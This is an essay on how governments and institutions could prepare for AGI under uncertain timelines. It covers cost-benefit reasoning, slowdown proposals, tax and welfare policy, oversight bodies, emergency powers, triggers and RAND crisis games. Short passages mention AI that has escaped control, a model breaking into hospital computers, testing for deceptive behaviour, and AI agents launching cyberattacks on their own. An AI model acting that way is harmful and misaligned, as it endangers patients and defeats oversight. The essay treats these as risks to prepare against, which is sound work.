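| Chance of AGI within ten years | System takes one year | System takes four years | System takes seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $30 million | $15 million |
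| 20% | $0 | $120 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $0 | $300 million | $150 million |

A 20% chance over ten years is 2% a year. The four-year system would be ready for AGI in any of the last six years, which together have a probability of 12%, and 12% of $1 billion is $120 million. That is more than the cost, so the ministry should start. The seven-year system would be ready for only the last three years and is worth starting now only if the chance of AGI is much higher. (Counting arrivals after ten years would make the slower projects look better.)

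The answer depends heavily on whether a sign comes before AGI. If none did, even the one-year system would be worth $180 million at a 20% chance, and the ministry should begin at once. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments would recognise a sign. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. Policy did not change dramatically after any of them, partly because people disputed at the time what each one meant.

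The rule fails when the loss is enormous and nobody can estimate it. Someone who puts the loss at $1,000 trillion, roughly a decade of world output, can use a one-in-a-million chance to justify spending $1 billion, and do the same for any number of other imagined disasters. The rule also assumes that the preparation will work. If the ministry's system has only a one-in-three chance of suiting the job losses that actually happen, the $120 million in the table falls to $40 million. And the rule compares preparing only with doing nothing, but the ministry could also spend the money on people who are out of work today.

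Sarma and colleagues have a chapter on the same dispute. The case for assuming that AGI could come soon is that preparing too late could do much more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the results could include dangerous systems without safeguards and chaotic emergency regulation. If governments prepare now and it arrives in 2050, they will only have paid early for expertise and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

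The case against preparing early is that too much preparation does real harm that is hard to see. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, hold back open-source developers, and hinder defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

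They propose to resolve the dispute by looking for actions that are valuable no matter when AGI arrives. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them. On security they go further and want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous ability that nobody has prepared for could do far more harm than building a testing laboratory too early.

Most of these doubts are about expensive preparations, but discussion and planning are much cheaper. Suppose the ministry spent two years and $5 million deciding who would qualify for help, drafting the law and designing the payment system, and that this cut the remaining work from four years to two. It could then wait for the two-year sign and still be ready in time in every case where the four-year project would have been. It would spend the other $95 million only if the sign appeared.

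### Early rules may fix the wrong problem

The royal commission understandably worried about dust, since that was the problem people could see. Similarly, the 2021 draft of the AI Act set out detailed duties for hiring software but had no chapter on general-purpose models, which soon became the main subject of debate. A government that regulated for AGI today might make a similar mistake.

This objection is a good one against detailed early rules but a weak one against early discussion, which might show a government that it has picked the wrong problem. It also matters whether anyone can correct a rule later. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies decide in advance which new abilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter controls, and review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Sarma and colleagues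 are more cautious about automatic controls, because the right threshold is hard to specify beforehand and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Xavier has not tested his framework, and automatic controls would be only as good as the guess behind them, but officials would not have to start debating stricter controls during an emergency.

Legislators who can revise a law may still leave its faults in place. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the amendments only gave the EU more time. But legislators did add at least one new ban, which from December 2026 will cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

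### False alarms cost trust

In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped the campaign after reports that some of them had developed a rare nerve disorder. People who have lived through a false alarm like that have reason to doubt the next warning. AI has had false alarms too, including Marvin Minsky's predictions in 1970.

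Legg took this risk with the universities. He says he told them, "In 10 years, we're going to have it." That is firmer than his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, a vice-chancellor who reorganised a medical school on his advice may not listen to the next computer scientist.

Giving a probability is more honest than making a flat prediction, and somewhat safer. A one-in-five forecast isn't proved wrong if AGI doesn't arrive, although a newspaper may still report it as a failed prediction. Choosing no-regret measures helps more, because they are worth their cost whether or not AGI arrives soon. For example, a ministry that can pay unemployment benefits within days could use that ability in the next ordinary recession, so the preparation wouldn't look like a response to a false alarm.

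Some successful preparations will look like false alarms. If a hospital repairs its network and an attack then fails, most patients will never know about the danger. So officials can't judge preparation only by whether something terrible happened, and they should say at the start what else they expect to gain from it.

### Forecasts can bring about what they predict

Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The observation became known as Moore's Law, and the American semiconductor association used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. A company that expected its rivals to keep up that pace had to do the same, and Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

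Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI can work the same way. A forecast that AGI is near attracts money and talented researchers, which may bring it nearer, while a forecast that it is far away may reduce investment. Talk of a race between countries could have a stronger effect, since a government that believes its rival is about to win has a reason to hurry and to cut safety tests. This framing easily enters advice on preparation. The RAND study, for example, recommends that the American government build testing capacity and track AI's abilities, and also that it maintain the country's competitive advantage.

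Forecasting AGI won't produce it if current methods can't. The chip industry kept up with Moore's law because its engineers kept finding ways to do so. Discussing the consequences of AGI also has little influence compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are already spending on data centres. For example, a law faculty that asks who would be liable for an AI lawyer's mistakes gives investors little reason to buy more chips.

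The objection applies much more strongly to a minister who announces that the country must reach AGI first. Shared forecasts can also help people coordinate on safety. If the public, the companies and the regulator all expect AI to gain a dangerous ability around 2030, they have a common deadline for finishing the safeguards.

### It may already be too late to prepare

Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, a seven-year project that starts now will finish too late, and so will many four-year ones. Sarma and colleagues accept that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend, and they call this an argument for urgency. Some work can be sped up, such as fixing known weaknesses in a hospital's computers, but even an urgent effort can't train a generation of teachers in two years.

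*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. It discusses how to get those institutions to act faster. The alternative is to give them more time by slowing AI down, which people at the leading companies began to discuss in the summer of 2026.

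On 28 July, 1,134 employees of those companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that by the next day it had 1,224 signatories and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

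The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but does not call for an immediate one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter argues that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The ministry's $5 million plan follows the same reasoning, since a small cost now makes a quick response possible later.

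The companies asked for a government's help because none of them wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower, safer race. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff, and the other builds the dangerous system anyway. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both keep racing. An agreement could let them both slow down if each could check that the other was complying.

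In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three American state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems. A private agreement would be quicker than a treaty, but it might break competition law, and it would not bind a company that refused to join.

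Eight days later Amodei published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

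Others disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can sometimes wait without an agreement, though delaying one product is a much smaller setback than falling behind for years. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Without American support, the international effort the July letter asked for would be very hard to organise.

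There are also good arguments against slowing down that don't depend on who makes them. Patients would wait longer for any medicines that better AI helped to discover. Countries or companies outside an agreement to slow down could catch up, and they might be less careful. An agreement among today's leaders could also protect them from newcomers, and the public would have trouble telling a desire for that protection from a sincere concern for safety.

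Extra time also helps little unless somebody uses it. At a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, the ministry's seven-year project had only a 6% chance of being ready in time to help. If a slowdown delayed every possible arrival date by three years, that chance would double to 12%, but only if the ministry had already started.

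## What would institutions have to decide in advance?

Starting early helps an institution only if it knows what it has to decide. A finance ministry, an examination board and a court would have to make quite different decisions before AGI arrived, and what they can still do depends on how many years they have. The table compares arrival in 2029, 2036 and 2056. This section uses METR's definition of AGI, which is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work at an expert's standard.

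| Decision | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years | No-regret measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and taxes | Extend existing benefits and borrow to pay for them | Introduce new benefits and move taxes off wages in stages | Let a public investment fund grow for decades | Benefits that reach people within days; monthly wage figures by occupation |
| Education and training | Change exams and help people already in work | Redesign professional training | Revise courses on the usual cycle | Exams that show what pupils can do alone; places for adult students |
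| Testing and oversight | Borrow experts and rely on the access developers agree to | Set up a permanent testing body with legal powers | Replace the tests many times as AI changes | Public experts who can examine a model themselves |
| Emergency powers | Work out how to use existing powers | Pass narrow new powers with court review | Repeal powers nobody has needed | Ways to keep services running without AI |
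| Sharing between countries | Sign contracts for access to AI | Negotiate tax treaties | Build shared institutions | A tax authority that can tax foreign digital services |

Many policies make sense only for some of these dates. Sarma and colleagues give the example of waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that losses will build up slowly. Strict safety requirements for the next few models assume that dangerous abilities are close. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state such assumptions openly and to plan when to reconsider them.

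### Income and taxes if people earn less

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a collection of tasks of differing complexity, and assume that machines gradually take over the more complex ones. Wages can keep rising for a while, because people doing the remaining tasks have more machines to help them. For example, an architect whose software produces the drawings can take on more buildings. Wages fall if automation outpaces the growth of capital, and collapse if machines can do every task. In one scenario, there is always more complex work for people to do. In the others, AI that can do every human task arrives in 20 years or in five.

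A government can't use the model to determine which scenario it is in, since that depends on whether human work has an upper limit of complexity. But the model shows that healthy wages today are weak evidence about wages after AGI. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, add that owners of capital could receive a much larger share of income even if many well-paid jobs remained. A government might then want to redistribute income even without mass unemployment.

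Taxes on wages also fund much of what governments do. Suppose AI replaces 10,000 insurance clerks who each earned $30,000 and paid $6,000 in tax. The government loses $60 million a year and has 10,000 more people to support. If the AI costs $5,000 for each job it replaces, the insurers save $250 million, and a 25% tax on that extra profit would bring in $62.5 million, slightly more than the clerks paid. But if competition makes the insurers cut their prices, the savings go to customers, and the government can recover the money only by taxing what people spend. If the insurers report their profits abroad, the government may collect no tax on them.

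OpenAI, whose products could cause such losses, wants to move taxes in this direction. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces proposals to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists other proposals, including a four-day week, safety nets that expand automatically and a public wealth fund. AI companies would help finance the fund, which would invest in AI and other businesses and pay dividends directly to citizens.

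A fund of $1 trillion that paid out 4% a year would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $118 a year. To give everyone $10,000 a year, it would have to be 85 times as large. If it grew by 5% a year and paid nothing out, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in three years, $1.6 trillion in ten and $4.3 trillion in thirty. A fund therefore can't replace many wages if AGI comes soon, unless AI makes its investments far more valuable. This could happen, and it is the best argument for having a fund, because shares in the right companies would gain most when people most needed the dividends.

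To OpenAI's credit, AI companies would have to contribute. But the fund would also give every citizen a financial reason to want those companies to prosper, even when voting on how strictly to regulate them. OpenAI's paper also recommends building the electricity grid faster, which would benefit data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants of up to $100,000 for research that builds on them. Anthropic is also providing $200 million for trials and evaluations of public policies, according to Amodei. Such trials are useful on any timeline, but a government should want some that neither company has paid for.

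The most systematic comparison of policies is *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind. It assesses eleven policies by four criteria: whether they give people agency and democratic power, whether they protect welfare, whether governments could carry them out, and whether they would hold up in different scenarios. These criteria can conflict. For example, generous monthly payments would protect people's welfare, but if the economy no longer needed their work, recipients couldn't threaten to strike and might have little influence over it. Shares with voting rights might give them more say but would take longer to arrange.

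The DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. It considers disruptions ranging from mild, temporary job losses to an economy that needs no human labour, and recommends a "least regret" plan based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated system of several software agents carried out the assessment, so the results are closer to organised opinion than to evidence from trying the policies.

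Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a set level, and pays less as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop at an income of $24,000. Officials don't have to work out whether AI caused a loss of income or predict when losses will come. If a million people who earned more than $24,000 lose all their income, the scheme costs $12 billion more that year, and if nobody does, it costs nothing extra. But the bill grows just as revenue from wage taxes shrinks, and a tax office that learns people's incomes only once a year would pay them too late.

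Central banks couldn't do the same job. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek calls monetary policy a blunt instrument for a fall in demand that starts when particular kinds of work are disrupted. A lower interest rate makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, but it doesn't provide an income for an accountant whose clients now use AI instead. He would leave that support to taxes and public spending.

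Paying people after they lose work doesn't change an employer's reasons for replacing them. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that automates keeps all the savings, while the loss of its workers' spending hurts every company. Suppose there are ten similar companies, and replacing one worker saves the employer $10,000 a year but costs the ten companies $15,000 in combined profits because the worker buys less. The employer bears a tenth of that cost, $1,500, so it gains $8,500 by replacing the worker, although the companies together are $5,000 worse off. A 25% tax on profits would cut its gain to $6,375 without changing its decision. A basic income wouldn't change the decision either, because people receive it whether or not they have jobs. A tax of $13,500 on each automated job, equal to the cost to the other nine companies, would make replacing the worker unprofitable.

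That is a good argument against expecting a basic income to slow automation, but a weaker one for an automation tax. The comparison leaves out political feasibility and other costs of the tax, and it matters only if lost wages reduce demand that much. Imas and Trammell discussed with Patel why a collapse in demand is unlikely, since whoever receives the savings can spend or invest them. Tax inspectors would also have trouble identifying an automated job. A bank that doubles its business without hiring or dismissing anyone may still have automated the jobs it would otherwise have created.

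*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead, with a surcharge at the point of sale. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and developers already charge by the token. The surcharge would be easier to collect, but it might not raise enough. In the insurance example, the clerks paid $60 million in tax and the AI costs $50 million, so even a 100% surcharge wouldn't replace the lost revenue. The surcharge would also make AI more expensive for hospitals that use it to look for tumours, and it could miss companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

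If change comes slowly, smaller measures may be enough. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* recommends wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If the insurance covered 50% of the difference, a clerk who moved from $30,000 to $20,000 would receive $5,000 a year for a limited period. The roadmap also cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. Even a 30-year transition could therefore cause sudden waves of unemployment, so a ministry would need to be able to pay many new claims quickly.

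The political economist Andy Hall thinks redistribution plans written by AI companies can't work, even if the economics are good. In an essay reposted in Brothers Judd Blog's *ACHIEVING ABEL* (2026), he predicts a politics of "jobless prosperity", in which voters are furious because the economy is booming without them. He argues that the people affected usually have to force a new social contract on the powerful, and that the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. His objection is a good reason for legislatures not to adopt a company's plan in full. They could still have their own officials publish the cost of several options for voters to choose between.

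### Education and professional training

A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. A student who begins a British medical degree this autumn will need about ten years to qualify as a general practitioner. If AGI arrives in 2036, both will still be studying, on courses designed before it came. If it arrives in 2029, a medical school will hardly have time to change its course, and would do better to let students transfer to another course without losing years of credit.

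Professional bodies have a more awkward decision to make about whether to preserve junior jobs. Trainee lawyers learn partly by reading hundreds of contracts, which AI can increasingly do for less money. A firm that stops hiring trainees saves their salaries and can still recruit experienced lawyers from its competitors. If every firm does this, in ten years there will be few experienced lawyers to recruit. The shortage wouldn't matter much if AGI could do senior work by then, but it would if AGI took 30 years. Unnecessary training would cost a few years' salary per trainee, while replacing a missing generation of lawyers would take a decade or more. A bar association that can't tell which will happen therefore has reason to keep enough training places open, perhaps by having all firms share the cost.

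Regulators would also have to decide when a professional must approve an AI's work and how much checking that approval requires. If the law lets AI draft prescriptions but requires a doctor to approve them, a doctor who approves 300 an hour spends 12 seconds on each. The rule would still make her liable for mistakes, but it would do little to prevent them. A regulator could limit the number of approvals, require checks of a random sample, or let AI prescribe some drugs without a doctor's approval. It can test all three options now, because the question arises with AI much weaker than AGI.

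Writing a curriculum for an economy with little desk work requires some idea of what people would do instead. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on a series of policy exercises, recommends trying out shorter working weeks, national service and an expansion of paid care before a crisis leaves no time to discuss them. Schools could use the results. In the meantime, they lose nothing by keeping some supervised exams and offering more places to adults, who may need a second profession even if AGI never comes.

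### Testing and oversight of advanced systems

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyberattack skills, biological threats and deceptive behaviour. If this worked, the government could make the tests compulsory for models released in the United States.

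The proposed standards body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" from their benchmark scores. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the body would update its evaluations every quarter. Benchmark scores track a model's abilities more closely than the computing thresholds in existing laws do, but a government that wanted notice before training began would still need those thresholds.

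Hassabis would have the industry provide most of the money and technical experts, along with computing power for large tests, and would put independent specialists and open-source representatives on the board, as Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* explains. His own company would be among those funding the body and submitting models to it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, he avoids an accusation of regulatory capture by exempting start-ups and universities whose models aren't at the frontier. The exemption answers the suspicion that large companies want rules to hold back small ones, but a regulator might still go easy on the companies that fund it.

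Zvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Peter Wildeford raises this second concern. Zvi agrees that a body like FINRA would need a government regulator above it, as FINRA has. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but an AI company could leave a voluntary scheme as soon as it expected a bad result.

Several of the critics Zvi quotes ask why the proposal is so mild when Hassabis thinks AGI could have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Noah Smith calculates that this would mean living standards rising 50-fold in ten years, or about 48% a year. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that there is no plan for what to do once a test shows that a model is dangerous. The proposal allows the body to coordinate a slowdown, but Aaron Scher doubts that the body could verify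 or enforce one. Other critics think the proposal goes too far, including Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, who thinks existing laws are enough.

Eli Tyre raises the problem of models that a company never releases. A laboratory could use a powerful model for a year to build a better one without ever having to test it under a rule that requires testing 30 days before release. Sarma and colleagues also want security tests before deployment, by evaluators with trusted access to the model. A legislature could cover unreleased models by requiring a test before a company gives a model broad access to the company's own systems, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

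Thirty days may be enough to look for known dangers, but it would be too short for Shane Legg's search for ordinary tasks a system can't do, which could take two months or longer. Sarma and colleagues report that AI often masters leading benchmarks within two years, so they recommend secret test questions, frequent replacements and evaluators from outside the companies. A government that hires such evaluators now can have them test whatever models appear, and would rely less on the auditors that companies choose under the White House Accord.

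### Emergency powers and continuity of government

Suppose a model in a company's data centre appears to be breaking into hospital computers, but the company insists something else is responsible. A minister would need to know whether she can order the company to switch the model off, how much evidence she needs, and when a court can review the order. If nobody has decided these things beforehand, she may act too late or claim more power than she needs.

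OpenAI's paper proposes "containment playbooks" for AI that has escaped control. A developer knows best how to isolate its systems, but it loses money whenever they are off, so it shouldn't write the playbooks alone. RAND recommends that governments have plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, from routine information exchange to emergency intervention. Participants in its exercises worried that a few companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

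A government that can take control of widely used AI could become dangerous too. It might cut off a newspaper's tools during an election, or keep a temporary power for years. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 shows how to limit this risk. Ministers can make emergency regulations quickly, but these lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. An AI law could use similar limits and allow a company to challenge an order in court while obeying it. Time limits would not help with an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the law would need other measures, such as warning likely targets.

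Continuity of government means keeping essential public services and lines of authority working in a crisis. If a minister switches off an AI model that a pensions agency relies on, pension payments stop too. The agency could prepare by processing some claims without AI every month. That would be easy in 2029, when most of its staff will remember the old procedure, but by 2056 nobody may remember it, so a slow transition makes regular practice more important. Because AI can already imitate voices, officials also need a way to confirm orders without relying on voice recognition, such as calling back on a known number.

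### Sharing gains between countries

Most countries have no company capable of building the most advanced AI. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80000_Hours, 2026), Leicht argues that by default these countries will bear the risks of AI and receive few of its benefits. If AI becomes a basic input to the economy, the countries that own it could pull further ahead. He even asks whether a country without access to AI would still be sovereign.

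If the clerks in the insurance example worked in Manila for an American insurer, the Philippines would lose their wages and taxes, while the insurer and its AI supplier would make their extra profits elsewhere. A Philippine token tax wouldn't help, because the insurer would no longer be buying anything in the Philippines. RAND recommends that countries coordinate on AI taxes and trade to keep companies from moving profits to wherever taxes are lowest. But countries that import AI would want different agreements from countries that lose service exports to it, and the latter would have less to bargain with.

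A company could also promise to share its gains. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes the Windfall Clause, which commits AI companies in advance to donating a large share of profits above a very high threshold. A company that promised half of its profits above $200 billion would owe $50 billion on profits of $300 billion and nothing on profits of $150 billion. Such a promise is easy to make now, when huge profits are uncertain, and tempting to break later. OpenAI capped early investors' returns and said any excess would go to its nonprofit, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A binding treaty or tax would be harder to abandon, but also much harder to agree on.

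Jang discusses a different approach, in which central banks aim for steady growth in total spending and let prices fall as AI makes production cheaper. Anyone with an income could then afford more without a special programme. This does little for the clerk in Manila, who needs an income before lower prices can help. Poorer countries could more safely begin with what they need however quickly AI advances, such as reliable electricity, their own technical experts and contracts that don't let a single foreign supplier cut off public services.

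### Triggers

A trigger lets an institution decide now and act later. It can start a measure automatically or only require officials to meet and reconsider their plans. In the United States, an automatic trigger already gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes set levels.

Based on its policy exercises, RAND recommends emergency spending that legislators approve in advance and that starts when job losses pass a threshold. Sarma and colleagues are warier of automatic responses in general. Both positions are reasonable, but automatic triggers are better suited to income support than to shutdowns, because mistaken payments are easier to correct. If faulty statistics trigger a benefit payment, the government loses some money, but it goes to people who may need it. If a faulty test shuts down a model that hospitals depend on, patients could be harmed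 before anyone finds the mistake.

Institutions would also have to choose which statistics trigger a review. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment, so a trigger based only on unemployment could come late. But in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages may rise for some time before they collapse, so average wages could be misleading too. A labour ministry would do better to track pay and hiring in particular occupations and start a review when several of these measures fall together.

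Two of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest are specific enough to compare with current evidence. Public evidence doesn't show that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, but it doesn't rule it out either. METR's longest listed time horizon was at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate, and a two-week project takes a person about 80 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 80 hours in about nine months, around the start of 2027. If they doubled every eight months, they would reach 80 hours in late 2027.

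The required success rate makes an even bigger difference. By Todd's account, the best horizon at 80% success was only about three hours in May 2026. Reaching two weeks would require about a 26-fold increase, which would take until the end of 2027 with the faster doubling and until mid-2029 with the slower one. So a trigger defined only as "AI can complete a two-week project" could be met on dates two and a half years apart, depending on the success rate and doubling time.

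A government could replace this extrapolation with a test. It might choose 20 unpublished two-week projects, have a system attempt them without human help, and start a review if it completes at least 16. Having one engineer do each project for comparison would take 1,600 hours and cost $160,000 at $100 an hour. By chance, a system that succeeds 80% of the time would fall short of 16 in about 37% of such tests, and one that succeeds only 60% of the time would reach 16 in about 5%. Repeating the test with new projects would reduce both errors.

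The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure measures something different from the trigger, so it does not show that AI is halfway there.

Anthropic's figure covers only one company. If Anthropic did a fifth of the world's AI research and nobody else had automated any, AI would lead about 5% of the total. The figure also counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, which isn't the same as work it substantially automates. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks. Claude leads 26, and in the other 74 a person decides what to do while Claude writes most of the code. If "substantially automated" means AI does most of the labour, the laboratory is far above 50%. If it means no person is needed,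 the laboratory may be close to zero, because people supervised even the 26 tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. This may be the only practical way to rate so much of it, but outside evaluators should check a sample.

The speed of the change still matters. If the share kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50% in February 2027. Six months of one company's figures is too little to rely on, and the remaining tasks may be harder. But the whole rise could easily happen between two annual reviews.

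Sarma and colleagues want all the leading laboratories to measure research automation in the same way. No laboratory has much reason to go first, since a high figure could attract regulators and a low one could worry investors. Governments could solve this by requiring them all to report confidentially on the same date. They would have to define what counts as a research task and require laboratories to report separately how much of the labour AI does, how often people have to correct it, and who chooses what to study. The last of these may be the most important for planning, because it shows whether people still control the direction of research.

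### When a discussion becomes a plan

Some institutions have started to consider AGI or futures close to it. In October 2023, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints. The law requires the Pentagon's steering committee on the future of AI to consider AGI. Neither the scenarios nor the legal requirement commits anyone to a particular response.

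The AI companies' capability thresholds go further, because each one comes with a planned response. A labour ministry could do the same for wages. If pay fell by 5% within a year in any three large office occupations, its plan might require the minister to report to parliament within 30 days and allow the benefits agency to begin paying from a fund parliament has already approved. A university could name in advance the dean who decides when a degree has to change, and guarantee that students already enrolled can switch courses.

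## How should the discussion be conducted?

Before a ministry or a university can agree on such a plan, people with different ideas of AGI have to discuss it. RAND has watched hundreds of officials and experts try this in its "Day After AGI" games, which put them in a fictional crisis while notetakers record what they argue about. When RAND published its first results in October 2025, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 player places at two hours a game. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND has now run hundreds of games.

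### A crisis meeting about AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game for 10 to 16 people, who don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the players ask questions, discuss their options and recommend what the president should do. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they reconsider their advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done earlier.

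RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgements on which the players' advice depended, the abilities the players wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had already written. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop through crises, and think the government is unlikely to rely mainly on laws passed in advance. They want to find out what is missing before a real crisis happens.

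The format of the games affects their results. People who have two hours to advise a president will mostly propose emergency measures and have little reason to ask whether anyone should build AGI. The games are set only 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. They can show how officials might react if AGI came very soon, but they are much weaker evidence of how the same people would plan for 2036 or 2056.

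### Advice that depended on the definition

In the Two Moonshots game, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

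Suppose one player takes AGI to mean a machine that can redesign itself and outpace every rival. If China could have that within a year, she has a year to act, which is too little time to pass an ordinary budget. Another player takes AGI to mean software that does office work as well as the average professional. He expects China to have a good product in a year but to take many more years to put it to use, so Congress has time for hearings. If they argue about emergency powers, neither is likely to persuade the other, because they disagree about what China is building.

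A facilitator could ask each of them what the president should do if the other's description of AGI were right. If they swapped recommendations, the group would know it had to settle what China was building before deciding what to do. If they didn't, their disagreement would have some other cause.

Predd and his co-authors found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who put safety first were willing to give up part of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A shared definition wouldn't settle that dispute, because it is partly about which danger matters more.

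The players chose their own definitions, so it is hard to be sure whether the definitions shaped their advice or the reverse. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China could have adopted a definition that justified it. RAND could test this by randomly assigning one definition to half of the groups and another to the rest, then comparing their advice. The finding is still a good reason to ask about definitions early, since asking takes a few minutes and the players were advising on relations between two nuclear powers.

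The players also had to judge whether the company's claim to have reached AGI was true, much as real governments had to when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The players wanted officials to be able to check such claims quickly.

### Other crises, other disagreements

In the Robot Insurgency game, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to prepare for war if they blamed China, to form an international coalition that included China if they blamed terrorists, and to work very closely with China if they thought AI agents were acting on their own. The government could hardly do all of these at once, so Smith and colleagues stress the need to identify an attacker quickly. But the players found some measures worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as protecting essential services and isolating data centres that might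 be compromised.

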